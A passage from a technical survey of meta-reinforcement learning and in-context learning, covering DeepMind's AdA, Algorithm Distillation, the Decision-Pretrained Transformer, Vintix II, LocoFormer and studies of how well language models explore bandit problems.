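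DeepMind also trained a version of AdA on a mixture of single-player and two-player cooperative tasks. It improved with more attempts on almost 90% of the held-out two-player tasks. In one hand-written task, an opaque wall separates two copies of AdA, which have to pass objects over it in a particular order. Over several attempts, the copies learned to divide the work and coordinate their movements, although the reward did not specifically encourage this.

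### The comparison with people

DeepMind recruited 100 players to measure how quickly people adapt to the same tasks. Each first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and the basic mechanics of XLand. A person can't forget a task and start again, so each player got only one lifetime of one, two, three, five or eight attempts on each of the 30 hand-written tasks. This gave about 19 players for each combination of task and lifetime length. Even the longest lifetime took less than six minutes.

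AdA and the human players both improved with more attempts, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as theirs, especially over the first few. This is the basis for "human-timescale" in the paper's title.

The result is better evidence of how quickly each group improved than of how skilled it was. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the researchers also plotted each group's scores relative to its own best. This corrects for a general handicap such as lag but also hides any real difference in skill.

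People and AdA differed more on individual tasks. In Small Workstation, the player has to combine eight objects on a tall plateau without knocking any off. AdA could solve the version with visible rules but people could not, probably because it demands very fine control. People solved a few tasks that AdA couldn't, including Spacer Tool, in which one object must be used as a tool to move others.

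The conditions also differed. People saw a much sharper image (800 × 600 pixels) and had unlimited time to read the goal and any visible rules before each attempt. AdA had practised in XLand for 100 billion steps, while the players had practised on 23 tasks.

### Memory that looks back

At every step, a recurrent network's hidden state keeps some information and discards the rest, often before there is any evidence of what will matter. If two objects vanish in the first attempt and the hidden state doesn't store the event, the network can't use it later.

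A Transformer, the kind of network used in most language models, keeps a separate record of each earlier step. At each new step, it computes a query from the current situation and compares it with a key attached to each record. It then averages the records' contents, giving the most weight to those whose keys best match the query. When AdA is about to pick up the objects again, this operation, called attention, lets it look up the moment when they vanished.

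AdA uses Transformer-XL, a Transformer variant designed for long sequences. Each of its six layers stores its inputs from the last 300 steps. A higher layer's inputs already contain information from the 300 steps stored by the layer below, so AdA can use information from up to 6 × 300 = 1,800 steps ago, which is just enough for six attempts of the maximum length.

The researchers compared three agents with the same number of weights to see how much attention matters. One used Transformer-XL, one used a plain recurrent network, and one used a recurrent network that could also attend to 64 of its past states, saved every eighth step. The plain recurrent network failed to adapt in XLand. Adding attention to it recovered most of the Transformer's performance, so a recurrent network can adapt here if it doesn't have to fit everything into its current state.

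Scores on lifetimes of five attempts kept rising as the researchers extended the agent's memory range from 1,800 to 4,200 steps, even though these lifetimes last at most 1,500 steps. This is probably because the 1,800-step range includes information relayed through several layers. Each layer has direct access to only 300 of those steps, or one long attempt, and the network seems to use direct records more easily than relayed ones.

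### Learning from short-range predictions

The Transformer's output feeds into Muesli, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts AdA's weights in the outer loop. Muesli adds a small recurrent network that predicts three things for the current step and each of the next four: the reward, the value (the expected return from that point) and the probability of each action. Training reduces three sums, each over i = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4:

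- Reward error: Σ (predicted reward − reward received i steps later)²
- Value error: Σ (predicted value − estimated return from i steps later)²
- Policy error: Σ KL(improved policy i steps later, predicted policy)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of difference that VariBAD applies to beliefs. The "improved policy" is AdA's current policy after Muesli raises the probabilities of actions that look better than average and lowers those of actions that look worse.

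Like EfficientZero, AdA learns a model of what its actions will lead to, but it uses the model during training and acts directly from its policy, without searching ahead. The model is fairly small because it predicts only the quantities that matter for choosing actions, not images.

### Why a large agent needs a teacher

DeepMind found it difficult to train a large Transformer by reinforcement learning from random weights, so it used distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. The researchers first trained a smaller agent, with 23 million weights in its Transformer, from scratch for 25 billion steps. This agent then served as a teacher for the first 4 billion steps of AdA's training. During those steps, AdA still chose its own actions and learned from rewards, but training also pulled its action probabilities toward those the teacher produced from the same history. AdA then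 continued training without the teacher.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* tests this with the two-player version, whose Transformer has 265 million weights. When trained from scratch for 22 billion steps, it did poorly compared with the 23-million-weight version trained the same way. When it had the teacher's help at the start, it clearly outperformed the smaller one.

A teacher helped even when it was the same size as its student. A new agent that began by imitating an identical, trained agent performed much better than an agent that had simply kept training, even counting the teacher's experience. The researchers suspect that early training leaves an agent with poor internal representations, which a new student avoids. BBF's periodic resets, described earlier, address a similar problem on Atari. A third generation improved on the second, but by less.

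Hoppmann and Scholz also count distillation among the key techniques for scaling up to AdA, along with the automatic curriculum, which picks training tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at the time.

### Size, compute and reliability

Using distillation, the researchers trained seven models whose Transformers had between 6 million and 265 million weights. After the same number of training steps, larger models scored higher, and their advantage grew with the number of attempts, so size improved adaptation more than it improved zero-shot performance.

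With the same amount of computation, a medium-sized model with 57 million Transformer weights performed best. The computation that trained the smallest model for 97 billion steps was enough for only 5 billion steps of the largest, partly because large Transformers ran inefficiently when producing one action at a time. When the researchers counted only the computation used to update the weights, larger models still performed better, though by a smaller margin than before.

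Most of these comparisons rest on a single training run per setting. When DeepMind trained one 76-million-weight version of AdA five times, the median scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.04. At least at that size, AdA's outer loop was much more reliable than that of RL², whose maze results depended so heavily on the starting weights that relying on a single run would be worrying.

### Longer lifetimes and demonstrations

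When AdA had trained on lifetimes of one to six attempts, it stopped improving after about 13, a limit similar to RL²'s in the mazes. DeepMind then trained agents on lifetimes of up to 24 attempts and quadrupled their memory range to 7,200 steps. To avoid increasing computation, DeepMind used a small recurrent network to summarise the stream of experience and stored only every fourth summary in the Transformer. These agents kept adapting through lifetimes of more than 30 minutes.

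The number of training attempts mattered more than the amount of memory. Longer lifetimes in training, which allow more attempts, helped even without extra memory, but extra memory alone didn't help. An agent apparently has to practise long-term learning before it can use the extra memory.

AdA could also learn from demonstrations, although it had never trained on them. In one experiment, a fine-tuned agent controlled the player during the first attempt while AdA received the observations and stored them in memory, and then AdA took over. On the median hand-written task, AdA scored higher than it did without the demonstration, whatever the number of attempts, but it did not match the demonstrator.

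The demonstrations worked best for short routes and for solutions with at most two production rules. When a solution needed three or more, AdA tended to remember only some of them and went back to exploring. Demonstrations by people on six of the tasks had similar results. They brought AdA close to the best possible performance on two navigation tasks but didn't enable it to solve any task it couldn't solve without them. In one of the two, AdA tended to head for a black cube on the left when the goal was a yellow one on the right, and a single demonstration corrected this.

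### Open versions of the recipe

DeepMind did not release XLand, so other researchers could not repeat the experiments directly. In *AMAGO*, Grigsby, Fan and Zhu (2023) provided an open-source agent that they describe as "conceptually similar to AdA". It uses reinforcement learning to train a long-memory Transformer, and their main concern was making this training reliable over long lifetimes. They note that nearly all earlier methods kept the discount factor γ at 0.99 or below because higher values made training unstable. AMAGO learns values for many discount factors at once and normally acts on one of at least 0.999. At 0.999, a reward 500 steps away keeps about 61% of its value, compared with less than 1% at 0.99.

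AMAGO also learns more from failed attempts. If the agent had to reach three places in order but reached only the first, the training program can replace the missed goals with things the agent achieved later in the attempt and treat the recording as a success at a different task. After tuning AMAGO on one environment from a collection of memory tests, Grigsby and colleagues applied the same settings to 38 others and set a new state of the art for the collection. Newer methods have since been compared with AMAGO. In October, *METTA* (2026) used it as one of its baselines on simulated robot-arm tasks and on mazes that give a reward only at the goal.

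*XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) rebuilds the environment but not the agent. It keeps XLand's system of goals, production rules and dead ends but moves it to a flat grid, where the agent receives a list of nearby tiles instead of an image. This simplification lets a single graphics processor run about a million training steps per second. The tasks are harder than AdA's in one respect, because the agent in the experiments has to discover the goal as well as the rules.

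Speed alone was not enough to reproduce AdA's results. Nikulin and colleagues trained an RL² agent with a plain recurrent network for one trillion steps, ten times as many as AdA, but it still performed well below the optimum on the most varied set of tasks. When they left some types of goal out of training, the agent did much worse on those goals, even in the simplest set. Their agent had no attention, teacher or curriculum, so its poor results aren't evidence against AdA's full method. If anything, they fit DeepMind's finding that plain recurrence isn't enough.

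### Agents that set their own goals

AdA depends on a generator that supplies a goal and a reward for every training task. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) removes this requirement with a method called ULEE, tested on XLand-MiniGrid. The environment gives no reward during training. Instead, a second agent searches each world for situations that the main agent would find hard to reproduce. ULEE selects one of these as the goal, preferring intermediate difficulty, and rewards the main agent for reaching it.

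ULEE measures difficulty by how often the main agent fails in the last attempts of a lifetime, after it has had time to adapt, so a goal that the agent misses at first but reliably reaches later counts as easy. The main agent, which uses a Transformer-XL like AdA's, doesn't receive a description of the goal and has to infer it from rewards.

On held-out tasks with the environment's own goals, ULEE's average return rose up to threefold over 30 attempts. It also reached more than twice as many goals within 20 attempts as random behaviour did. But the agent still failed completely on many tasks. On two of the three sets of tasks, Pappalardo found that it earned nothing on 60% of them, even after adapting.

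### From objects to robot bodies

Researchers have also used training over several attempts outside grids and game worlds. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) applies it to language models that play text-based games. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) applied it to walking robots at Skild AI. Their system is probably the closest successor to AdA that works in the physical world.

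In LocoFormer, each task is a different body. The researchers generated about 100,000 simulated robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels, and varied their proportions, weight and motors. The network receives no description of the body it controls, so it has to infer the body's properties from how it responds to commands, using a Transformer-XL memory that persists through falls and resets.

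Liu and colleagues tested LocoFormer in simulation on ten existing robot models absent from its training set, scoring how far each robot moved toward a random target on a scale from 0 to 1. LocoFormer averaged 0.96 with no practice and 0.98 after five seconds of practice. Specialist controllers trained on each robot averaged 0.99. A plain recurrent network with the same training reached only 0.37, which extends DeepMind's result on attention to a very different kind of task. A Transformer given exact details of the robot's body but a memory of only 64 steps scored 0.78, so a long memory helped more in this test than those details did.

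Most of the adaptation happened within seconds of the first attempt, which is why practice added so little on average. Practice helped more with TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, whose score rose from 0.87 to 0.96. Physical robots also learned across attempts. A four-legged robot that had to balance on its hind legs fell on its first attempt and walked stably on its third. When the researchers locked one of its knees during normal walking, it tipped forward, shifted its weight back and was walking on three legs after two or three seconds, although no robot in training had three legs.

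LocoFormer's rewards are easier to learn from than AdA's because the robot earns them at every step for moving at the commanded speed and staying upright, with penalties for jerky or wasteful movement, whereas AdA earns nothing until it reaches the goal. Liu and colleagues had to design the space of robot bodies by hand, which they think may be hard to do for other skills. Training took about 500 times as much computation as training a controller for a single robot.

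## Can a model learn to adapt by predicting recorded data?

RL² fell short of the Gittins index on the largest bandits, but when Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to copy the index's recorded choices, it matched the index on new bandits. Copying is a form of supervised learning, in which each input comes with the right answer and training makes that answer more probable. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) calls this supervised pretraining, and calls the method used for RL² and AMAGO reinforcement pretraining. Researchers usually collect the data in advance, and the network doesn't act in any environment while it trains.

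Supervised prediction can produce adaptation even when nobody designed the data to teach it. The best-known case is the large language model.

### Learning a task from a prompt

A language model trains on a huge collection of text to predict what comes next. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) found in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, could then pick up a task from examples in its input, or prompt. They typically gave it 10 to 100 solved examples followed by a new case to complete, and left its weights fixed. When the task was to remove stray symbols from a word, the model did better with more examples, and larger models gained more from them than smaller ones. On TriviaQA, a benchmark of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several.

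Brown and colleagues saw this as meta-learning, with pretraining on text as the outer loop and what they called "in-context learning" as the inner loop. They left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. The trivia result looks more like recognition. One question and its answer can't teach a model the answer to an unrelated question, so the examples probably helped by showing what kind of answer to give.

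Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, worked out how recognition could arise from prediction. The sentences of a document belong together, and a model that infers what kind of document it is reading can predict the next word better. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property of a document its concept. A prompt gives evidence about a concept in the same way:

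p(next word | prompt) = the sum, over concepts, of p(next word | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt).

Their example is the prompt "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was". Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of texts listing people give their nationalities and 80% give their occupations. Suppose also that "German" is 12 times as likely to follow Einstein's name in a nationality text as in an occupation text, and that the same ratio holds for Gandhi and "Indian". The odds in favour of nationality start at 0.25, rise to 3 after Einstein and reach 36 after Gandhi. The probability the model assigns to nationality has then risen from 20% to 97%, so it should continue with "Polish".

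Ortega and colleagues made the same argument for RL², with lifetimes in place of documents. Prompts differ from ordinary text, however, because a prompt may give Einstein's nationality and then Gandhi's, whereas a biography rarely would. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's predictions still become optimal as the number of examples grows, provided each example gives more information about the concept than the unusual format obscures. Their proof assumes that the model fits its training text exactly and that the prompt's concept is one of the concepts that generated that text. It therefore explains how a model identifies a task it already knows, but not how it could learn a new kind of task.

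Two recent studies have tested the Bayesian account more closely. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, whether it would say things typical of a certain personality, such as a narcissist. The prompt first showed it up to 128 similar questions answered in character. The chance that the model also answered in character stayed low for a while, rose steeply and then levelled off. They reproduced this curve with a simple belief model:

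log odds of the personality = log prior odds + evidence, where the evidence grows in proportion to N^(1−α).

N is the number of examples, and α is fitted to the data. If every example counted equally, as in the nationality example, α would be 0. In fact, the evidence grew more slowly than N, so later examples counted for less. With that correction, the belief model's predictions for held-out data correlated at 0.98 with the language model's behaviour.

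The other study, *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), found that a trained network can mix two prediction strategies, in proportions that change during training. The researchers trained small Transformers on simple tasks such as predicting the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn. One strategy is to memorise the training urns, work out which one the balls are coming from and predict from its proportions. The other is to count the colours drawn so far, like the coin predictor described earlier, which also works for new urns. A weighted mixture of the two strategies predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly. Counting got more weight when training included more urns. With a medium number of urns, counting dominated early in training and then gave way to memorising, which predicts the training urns better but takes longer to learn.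 Training for longer can therefore make a network worse at tasks it was not trained on.

### Recording agents while they learn

The same kind of training works with actions in place of words, but the recordings have to show the right thing. A recording of an expert shows a solved task, with no mistakes and no recovery from them, so a network that copies it learns how to perform and gets no examples of how to learn. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, recorded agents during their training instead. Their method, Algorithm Distillation, goes as follows:

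1. Draw a task and train an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent on it from scratch. Save every observation, action and reward in order, from the first clumsy attempts to the last good ones.
2. Repeat this for many tasks. Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 of these learning histories for each family of grid tasks and 4,000 for a 3D maze.
3. Cut the histories into stretches that span several attempts, and train a Transformer to predict each action from everything before it in the stretch. Training minimises −Σ log P(action | earlier observations, actions and rewards, current observation).
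4. Put the Transformer in a new task with an empty memory. Let it choose actions, and add each action and its result to its input.

The Transformer improves at a new task because it was trained on attempts recorded in the order they happened. In a learning history, the agent is usually a little better at the end of a stretch than at the beginning. To predict the agent's next action accurately, the Transformer has to infer from the earlier attempts how good the agent is by now and what it will do better next. In a new task, the earlier attempts are the Transformer's own. It predicts what a slightly better agent would do and takes that action, which gives it a slightly better record for its next prediction.

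In the Dark Room task, the agent has 20 steps to find an invisible goal in a 9 × 9 grid, and it observes only its own position. In Dark Key-to-Door, it must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which gives 81² = 6,561 possible tasks. Training covered fewer than 2,000 of these, and the Transformer came close to the best possible performance on tasks that were mostly new to it. It matched RL² on the grid tasks and came within 13% of it in the 3D maze, though RL² had trained by acting in the environment for a billion steps. A Transformer trained in the same way on expert recordings alone failed to explore or learn in most of the environments.

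Laskin and colleagues also varied how much history the Transformer received as input. It needed two to four attempts' worth to learn near-optimal behaviour. A much shorter history is too short to show any improvement, so the Transformer can only copy a fixed level of skill.

The Transformer learned from less experience than the agents it imitated. The agents that produced the grid histories used 100 simulated players in parallel, but each history recorded only one. That player's progress reflected what all 100 had experienced, so a Transformer that imitated it improved at the group's pace with only one player's experience. Keeping only every tenth attempt of a history had a similar effect, because the improvement from one attempt to the next was then larger. Still, a network that imitates a gradual learner tends to learn gradually, and the tests ran for 1,000 attempts on the grid tasks and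 160 in the maze, compared with a handful for AdA.

Copying a general-purpose algorithm may also leave the agent with fewer biases from its training tasks. In a ten-armed bandit experiment, the odd-numbered arms were better in 95% of training tasks, but the even-numbered arms were better in 95% of test tasks. RL² did well on tasks like those in training but not on the reversed ones, probably because it had learned to favour odd arms. Algorithm Distillation had learned to copy UCB, which initially treats all arms equally, and did nearly as well as UCB.

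### Predicting the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, removed the gradual part. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) trains on examples with three components:

- a context, which is a set of recorded steps from one task and can come from random behaviour;
- a query state from the same task;
- the best action in that state, as the answer to predict.

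DPT's context doesn't have to show any improvement, because the action it learns to predict comes from an expert who knows the task. In a new task, DPT starts with an empty context, draws each action from its predicted probabilities, and adds each finished attempt to the context.

DPT explores even though nothing in this training rewards exploration. Suppose an agent has searched most of a dark room and the goal is equally likely to be in any of the four remaining cells, three straight to its right and one straight above it. In the training examples that match this situation, the best action is "right" three quarters of the time and "up" one quarter of the time, so a network that fits the data gives those actions probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Drawing an action from these probabilities has the same effect as picking one of the four cells at random and taking the first step toward it. This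 is posterior sampling, the shortcut described earlier, and DPT does it without listing the tasks or calculating a belief.

At the next step, however, the agent might draw "up" and start switching between goals. Lee and colleagues therefore changed the method slightly for their proof that DPT is equivalent to posterior sampling. In this version, the network also receives the states and actions of the current attempt and treats those actions as correct. Once the agent has gone right, only goals to the right fit. In their experiments on tasks with several steps, they used the simpler version, which they call a convenient approximation.

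The proof assumes that the network fits the training distribution exactly. It also assumes that whoever collected the contexts had no inside knowledge of the task, since an expert's actions would give away the answer. Under these conditions, Lee and colleagues bound the regret, the total reward lost over K attempts compared with an agent that knows the task. Apart from logarithmic factors, the expected regret grows no faster than

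C · H^(3/2) · S · √(A · K),

where H is the number of steps in an attempt, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The loss per attempt therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√K. C measures how much more common any task is in testing than it was in training. For a task that could never have come up in training, C is infinite and the guarantee is empty.

The grid experiment by Zintgraf and colleagues showed that posterior sampling is also a lower target than the Bayes-optimal behaviour that RL² aims for. In practice, the easier training seems to make up for this. Lee and colleagues trained DPT on 80 goals in a 10 × 10 Dark Room and tested it on the other 20. On average, DPT solved these faster than Algorithm Distillation, and it reached a higher final return than RL². An agent that started from scratch made no significant progress in 40 attempts. Given recordings of random behaviour with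 an average return of 1.1, DPT achieved a return of 61.5. Algorithm Distillation did worse with the same recordings because it is trained to improve on the behaviour it sees, whereas DPT tries to take the best action immediately.

DPT can also explore better than the algorithm that gathered its data. Lee and colleagues gave it bandit problems in which the arms' payouts depended on a few shared hidden factors, so pulling one arm gave information about others. The data came from Thompson sampling, which did not use this structure. DPT learned the structure and did almost as well as an algorithm that was given it in advance.

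### Hundreds of tasks at once

Each of these experiments used one family of small tasks. In 2025, a team extended Algorithm Distillation to several very different families with an agent called Vintix. It did well on its training tasks but had limited success on new ones. In April 2026, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues switched to DPT in *Vintix II*. They trained a Transformer with 928 million weights on 710 million recorded steps from 209 tasks in ten domains, including robot arms, walking robots, driving, and heating and cooling buildings.

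Every training task has a demonstrator, a program that already performs it well. Polubarov and colleagues ran each demonstrator with varying amounts of random noise added to its actions, which produced recordings that ranged from poor to expert performance. They labelled each recorded state with the action the demonstrator would have taken without the noise.

Most of these tasks need continuous actions, such as the force on each joint of a robot, and several actions may be good. If a car can pass an obstacle on either side, a network that predicts the average of the two routes will steer into it. Vintix II avoids this with flow matching. During training, the network learns which way to move from a random starting point x₀ to reach the demonstrator's action a*, so its target is the difference a* − x₀. When it acts, it starts from a new random point and follows the learned directions in small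 steps. Different starting points can lead to different good actions, which preserves the link to posterior sampling.

Polubarov and colleagues held out 46 tasks from nine of the domains for testing. In the tenth, they reused training tasks and changed only the gravity and the thickness of the air or fluid. The table shows how Vintix II did on the 46 tasks when it began with an empty context. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 1 matches the demonstrator's performance.

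| Domain | What was new | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial-Benchmark (plant control) | 5 settings of the same plant | 1.0 on all five |
| MetaDrive (driving) | 4 road layouts | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| CityLearn (energy use in buildings) | 4 tasks covering 2 months of the year | 0.8 on all four |
| SinerGym (heating and cooling) | 11 tasks with a different climate | 0.9 or more on seven, −0.1 to 0.7 on four |
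| ControlGym (control problems) | 3 systems | 1.0, 1.0 and −4.5 |
| Kinetix (2D physics puzzles) | 6 puzzles | 1.0 on one, 0.0 to 0.4 on five |
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 5 manipulation tasks | 0.0, 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 |
| HumEnv (simulated human body) | 3 poses and movements | 0.0, 0.1 and 0.2 |
| Bi-DexHands (two robot hands) | 5 manipulation tasks | −1.3, −1.0, 0.1 and 0.3; one impossible to attempt |

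Vintix II scored at least 0.8 on 23 of the 46 tasks. Most of those 23 are variations on tasks it was trained on, such as the same building in different weather. It scored 0.1 or less on 13 tasks (counting the impossible one as 0), most of which require a movement that was not in its training data.

When Polubarov and colleagues put 2,500 steps of robot-arm demonstrations in the context, the score for unlocking a door rose from 0.2 to 0.9, and the score for inserting an object by hand rose from 0.1 to 1.0. On these tasks, the network could produce the right movements when given demonstrations but seldom found them by trial and error. Two other tasks, picking an object from a bin and closing a box, stayed at zero even with demonstrations. Polubarov and colleagues acknowledge that exploration remains a weakness of such models.

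With demonstrations, Vintix II beat the first Vintix by 63% on the held-out robot-arm tasks and by 17% on the two-handed ones, although the older agent received twice as many demonstration steps. Polubarov and colleagues also found that Vintix II's range of likely actions narrowed as they lengthened the context from 0 to 500 steps, as expected under posterior sampling. But those steps came from a demonstrator, so simple imitation would have had a similar effect.

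The design gives each group of tasks with the same kinds of observations and actions its own input and output networks, so the model can't attempt a task whose format no training task shared. This made the two-handed task impossible, and it also prevents Vintix II from working in a wholly new domain.

### Who supplies the answers

*Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) describes this kind of training in terms of two algorithms, one that collects the context and one that supplies the actions to predict. In Algorithm Distillation, the same learning agent does both. DPT separates them, so the context can be easy to collect, but the actions have to come from a source that can already solve the task.

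| Method | What the data must contain | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Text whose parts belong together | People who wrote it for other reasons |
| Algorithm Distillation | Whole learning histories, in order | Thousands of learning runs, each on a single task |
| DPT | Any interactions, plus the best action for each query | Exact solutions, or agents trained on each task |
| Vintix II | Noisy demonstrations, plus the demonstrator's action for each state | Trained agents, solvers and hand-written controllers |

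Only the language model's data takes little effort to collect, because people had already written the text. Few comparable archives of complete learning histories exist, since the finished agent is usually all that is worth keeping. Noisy demonstrations are an easier substitute to produce, but they may not vary enough. When Moeini and colleagues trained a version of Algorithm Distillation on optimal behaviour with added noise, it did not adapt to tasks outside its training distribution.

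The best actions are easy to calculate for a bandit or a small grid, but harder tasks require first training an agent by ordinary reinforcement learning to supply them. Lee and colleagues used 80 such agents in the Dark Room, each trained for 1,000 attempts, and DPT performed as well, or nearly as well, learning from them as from the best actions. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) lists the need for high-quality action labels as a drawback of DPT, and replaces both labels and rewards with preferences between recorded behaviours.

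The demonstrators for Vintix II needed much more training. Each one for the simulated human body trained for 30 million steps, and some of those for the two robot hands were still erratic after more than 1.5 billion. The physics-puzzle demonstrators started as general agents trained for one to three billion steps, which were then trained further on each puzzle. In other domains, the team could avoid reinforcement learning because the demonstrators could use information that the finished agent would lack. For the control problems, for example, they could read the system's hidden internal state.

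The need for demonstrators also limited which tasks Vintix II could learn from. Polubarov and colleagues dropped five control problems because no controller they tried was stable on them and reinforcement learning failed too. Their data has less than one recorded step per weight, while the research they cite on language models puts the best ratio at around 20. If the same ratio applied here, the network would need about 26 times as many recorded steps, each labelled by a demonstrator that can already do the task.

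## Can language models be trained to learn by trial and error?

Vintix II could often copy demonstrations in its context but seldom found the right movements by itself. Language models may have a similar weakness. GPT-3 learned from solved examples that people put in its prompt. An agent that learns by trial and error has to produce its own examples, and it sees results only for the actions it takes. If it wrongly dismisses an option and never tries it again, nothing in its context will correct the mistake. DPT explored because the answers it trained on reflected uncertainty about the task. Learning to predict ordinary text doesn't train a model in a comparable way to take actions to gain information.

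### Slot machines in a prompt

Suppose an agent faces five buttons. One gives a reward 60% of the time and the others 40% of the time. A "greedy" agent tries each button once, then always presses the one with the best average so far. The best button gives no reward on its first trial with probability 0.4, and at least one other button gives a reward with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 0.87. When both happen, the agent never presses the best button again, because that button's average stays at zero while a button that has given a reward always has an average above zero. This occurs in at least 0.4 × 0.87 ≈ 35% of runs.

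*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on this bandit. In each round, the prompt described the problem and the results so far, and the model chose a button. Most runs lasted 100 rounds. The researchers tested 32 prompt designs, made by combining five optional changes: presenting the buttons as advertisements, hinting that exploring is useful, replacing the list of past results with the number of times each button was chosen and its average reward, asking for probabilities instead of a single choice, and asking for step-by-step reasoning.

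With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best button after the early rounds in more than 60% of 20 longer, 500-round runs. In most of the other runs it settled on the best button quickly, so its average reward over 100 rounds looked respectable. With some prompt designs that asked for probabilities, GPT-4 instead kept pressing all the buttons about equally often and never used what it had learned.

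The only combination that worked on this bandit was GPT-4 with the hint, the summarised history and a repeated reminder to reason step by step. In 40 runs of 200 rounds, it ignored the best button for the whole second half in 3% of runs. This rose to 12% with the raw list of results instead of the summary, compared with 47% for the greedy rule. The summary matters because ordinary software did part of the learning by calculating the counts and averages. An RL² network has to learn to keep something like these in its hidden state. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that designing such a summary is itself difficult in more complex problems.

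### How newer models do

Models that reason before answering explore better, at least on simple problems. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, compared OpenAI's o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 with people who had played the same bandits. With two arms and ten choices, the reasoning models explored about as much as the people did. A harder version had four arms whose payouts drifted over 300 rounds, so the player had to keep rechecking arms that had once been poor. In that version, the models were worse than people at choosing arms to gain information.

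*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested newer models on three arms and gave them the average reward of each. When the arms had meaningless labels such as "f4tjo5", Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did about as well as UCB1. Their regret was 0.15 or 0.16, compared with 0.15 for UCB1, on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best arm) to 1 (always choosing the worst). But each arm in this comparison gave a fixed reward, so trying each one once was enough to find the best.

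The labels could also stop a model from exploring. When the researchers named the worst arm "Highest" and the best arm "Lowest", Qwen3-32B's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the scenario. These labels affected Gemini much less, and its regret was at most 0.27. Duan and colleagues blamed slow learning on a lack of prior knowledge. Language models have plenty of prior knowledge, but a model that relies on it too heavily may not collect the evidence that would correct it.

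Other tests from 2026 also found too little exploration:

- In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), models chose which of two other agents to give work to. They often committed to one within the first few of 50 rounds, sometimes to the worse one.
- *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, mainly changed how its behaviour looked. The rigid strategy underneath stayed the same.
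- In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning. How strongly they stated this intention had no correlation with how rare or novel their choices were.
- *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) reports that models misallocate noisy measurements. The newest model it tested was GPT-6.1 Sol, released in September, but that model ran at its lowest reasoning setting and might do better with more time to think.

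### Why practice on single attempts can narrow behaviour

Most reinforcement learning for language models rewards one attempt at a time. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model makes several attempts at the same task, each with no memory of the others. Training then makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

Suppose a key is in drawer A in 60% of tasks and in drawer B in the other 40%, and a model can open one drawer per attempt. A model rewarded for single attempts does best by always opening A. Opening B earns less reward on average, so training gradually removes that choice. If the model then gets three attempts at the same task, it still finds the key only 60% of the time, because it keeps opening A and the key doesn't move. A model rewarded across attempts can learn to open A first and then B if A is empty, which always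 finds the key by the second attempt. Training on single attempts gives the model no practice at switching, because it never has to act after a failure.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found this narrowing in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, where they measured how much each model's sequences of actions varied when it repeated the same tasks. The untrained model varied most, though it rarely succeeded, and ordinary reinforcement learning made behaviour much more uniform. Extra attempts then helped little. On Webshop, a simulated shopping site, a model trained with GRPO succeeded in 72.9% of tasks on its first attempt and had solved 73.0% by its third. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measures exploration more directly. When a small model, Qwen3-4B, explored environments with no task to complete, it found 28.5% of the things worth finding, but only 18.8% after GRPO training.

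The effect doesn't always occur. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, a model trained on single attempts visited 4.11 new states on its second attempt after failing the first, compared with 1.64 for the untrained model. The games it was trained on, such as Minesweeper, require a player to gather information within a single attempt, which may be why it kept exploring.

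### Rewarding a whole lifetime

RL² suggests placing several attempts in the model's context and rewarding the model for how well it does across all of them. The context then serves as the memory that the hidden state provides in RL². It can grow as attempts accumulate, and the model can reason about it in words.

Jiang and colleagues did this in a method called LaMer, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. A lifetime has up to three attempts and ends at the first success. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next try. The task then restarts from the same position, with the earlier attempts and reflections in the context. Training gives each action the following return:

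return = reward in the rest of this attempt + 0.6 × reward of the next attempt + 0.36 × reward of the one after that.

Rewards are also discounted within each attempt. An action that fails but reveals something useful can still earn credit. The factor of 0.6 encourages the model somewhat to succeed early. A factor of 0.9 worked better on Minesweeper, where information from early moves is particularly valuable. The reflections are also trained, using the reward from the next attempt.

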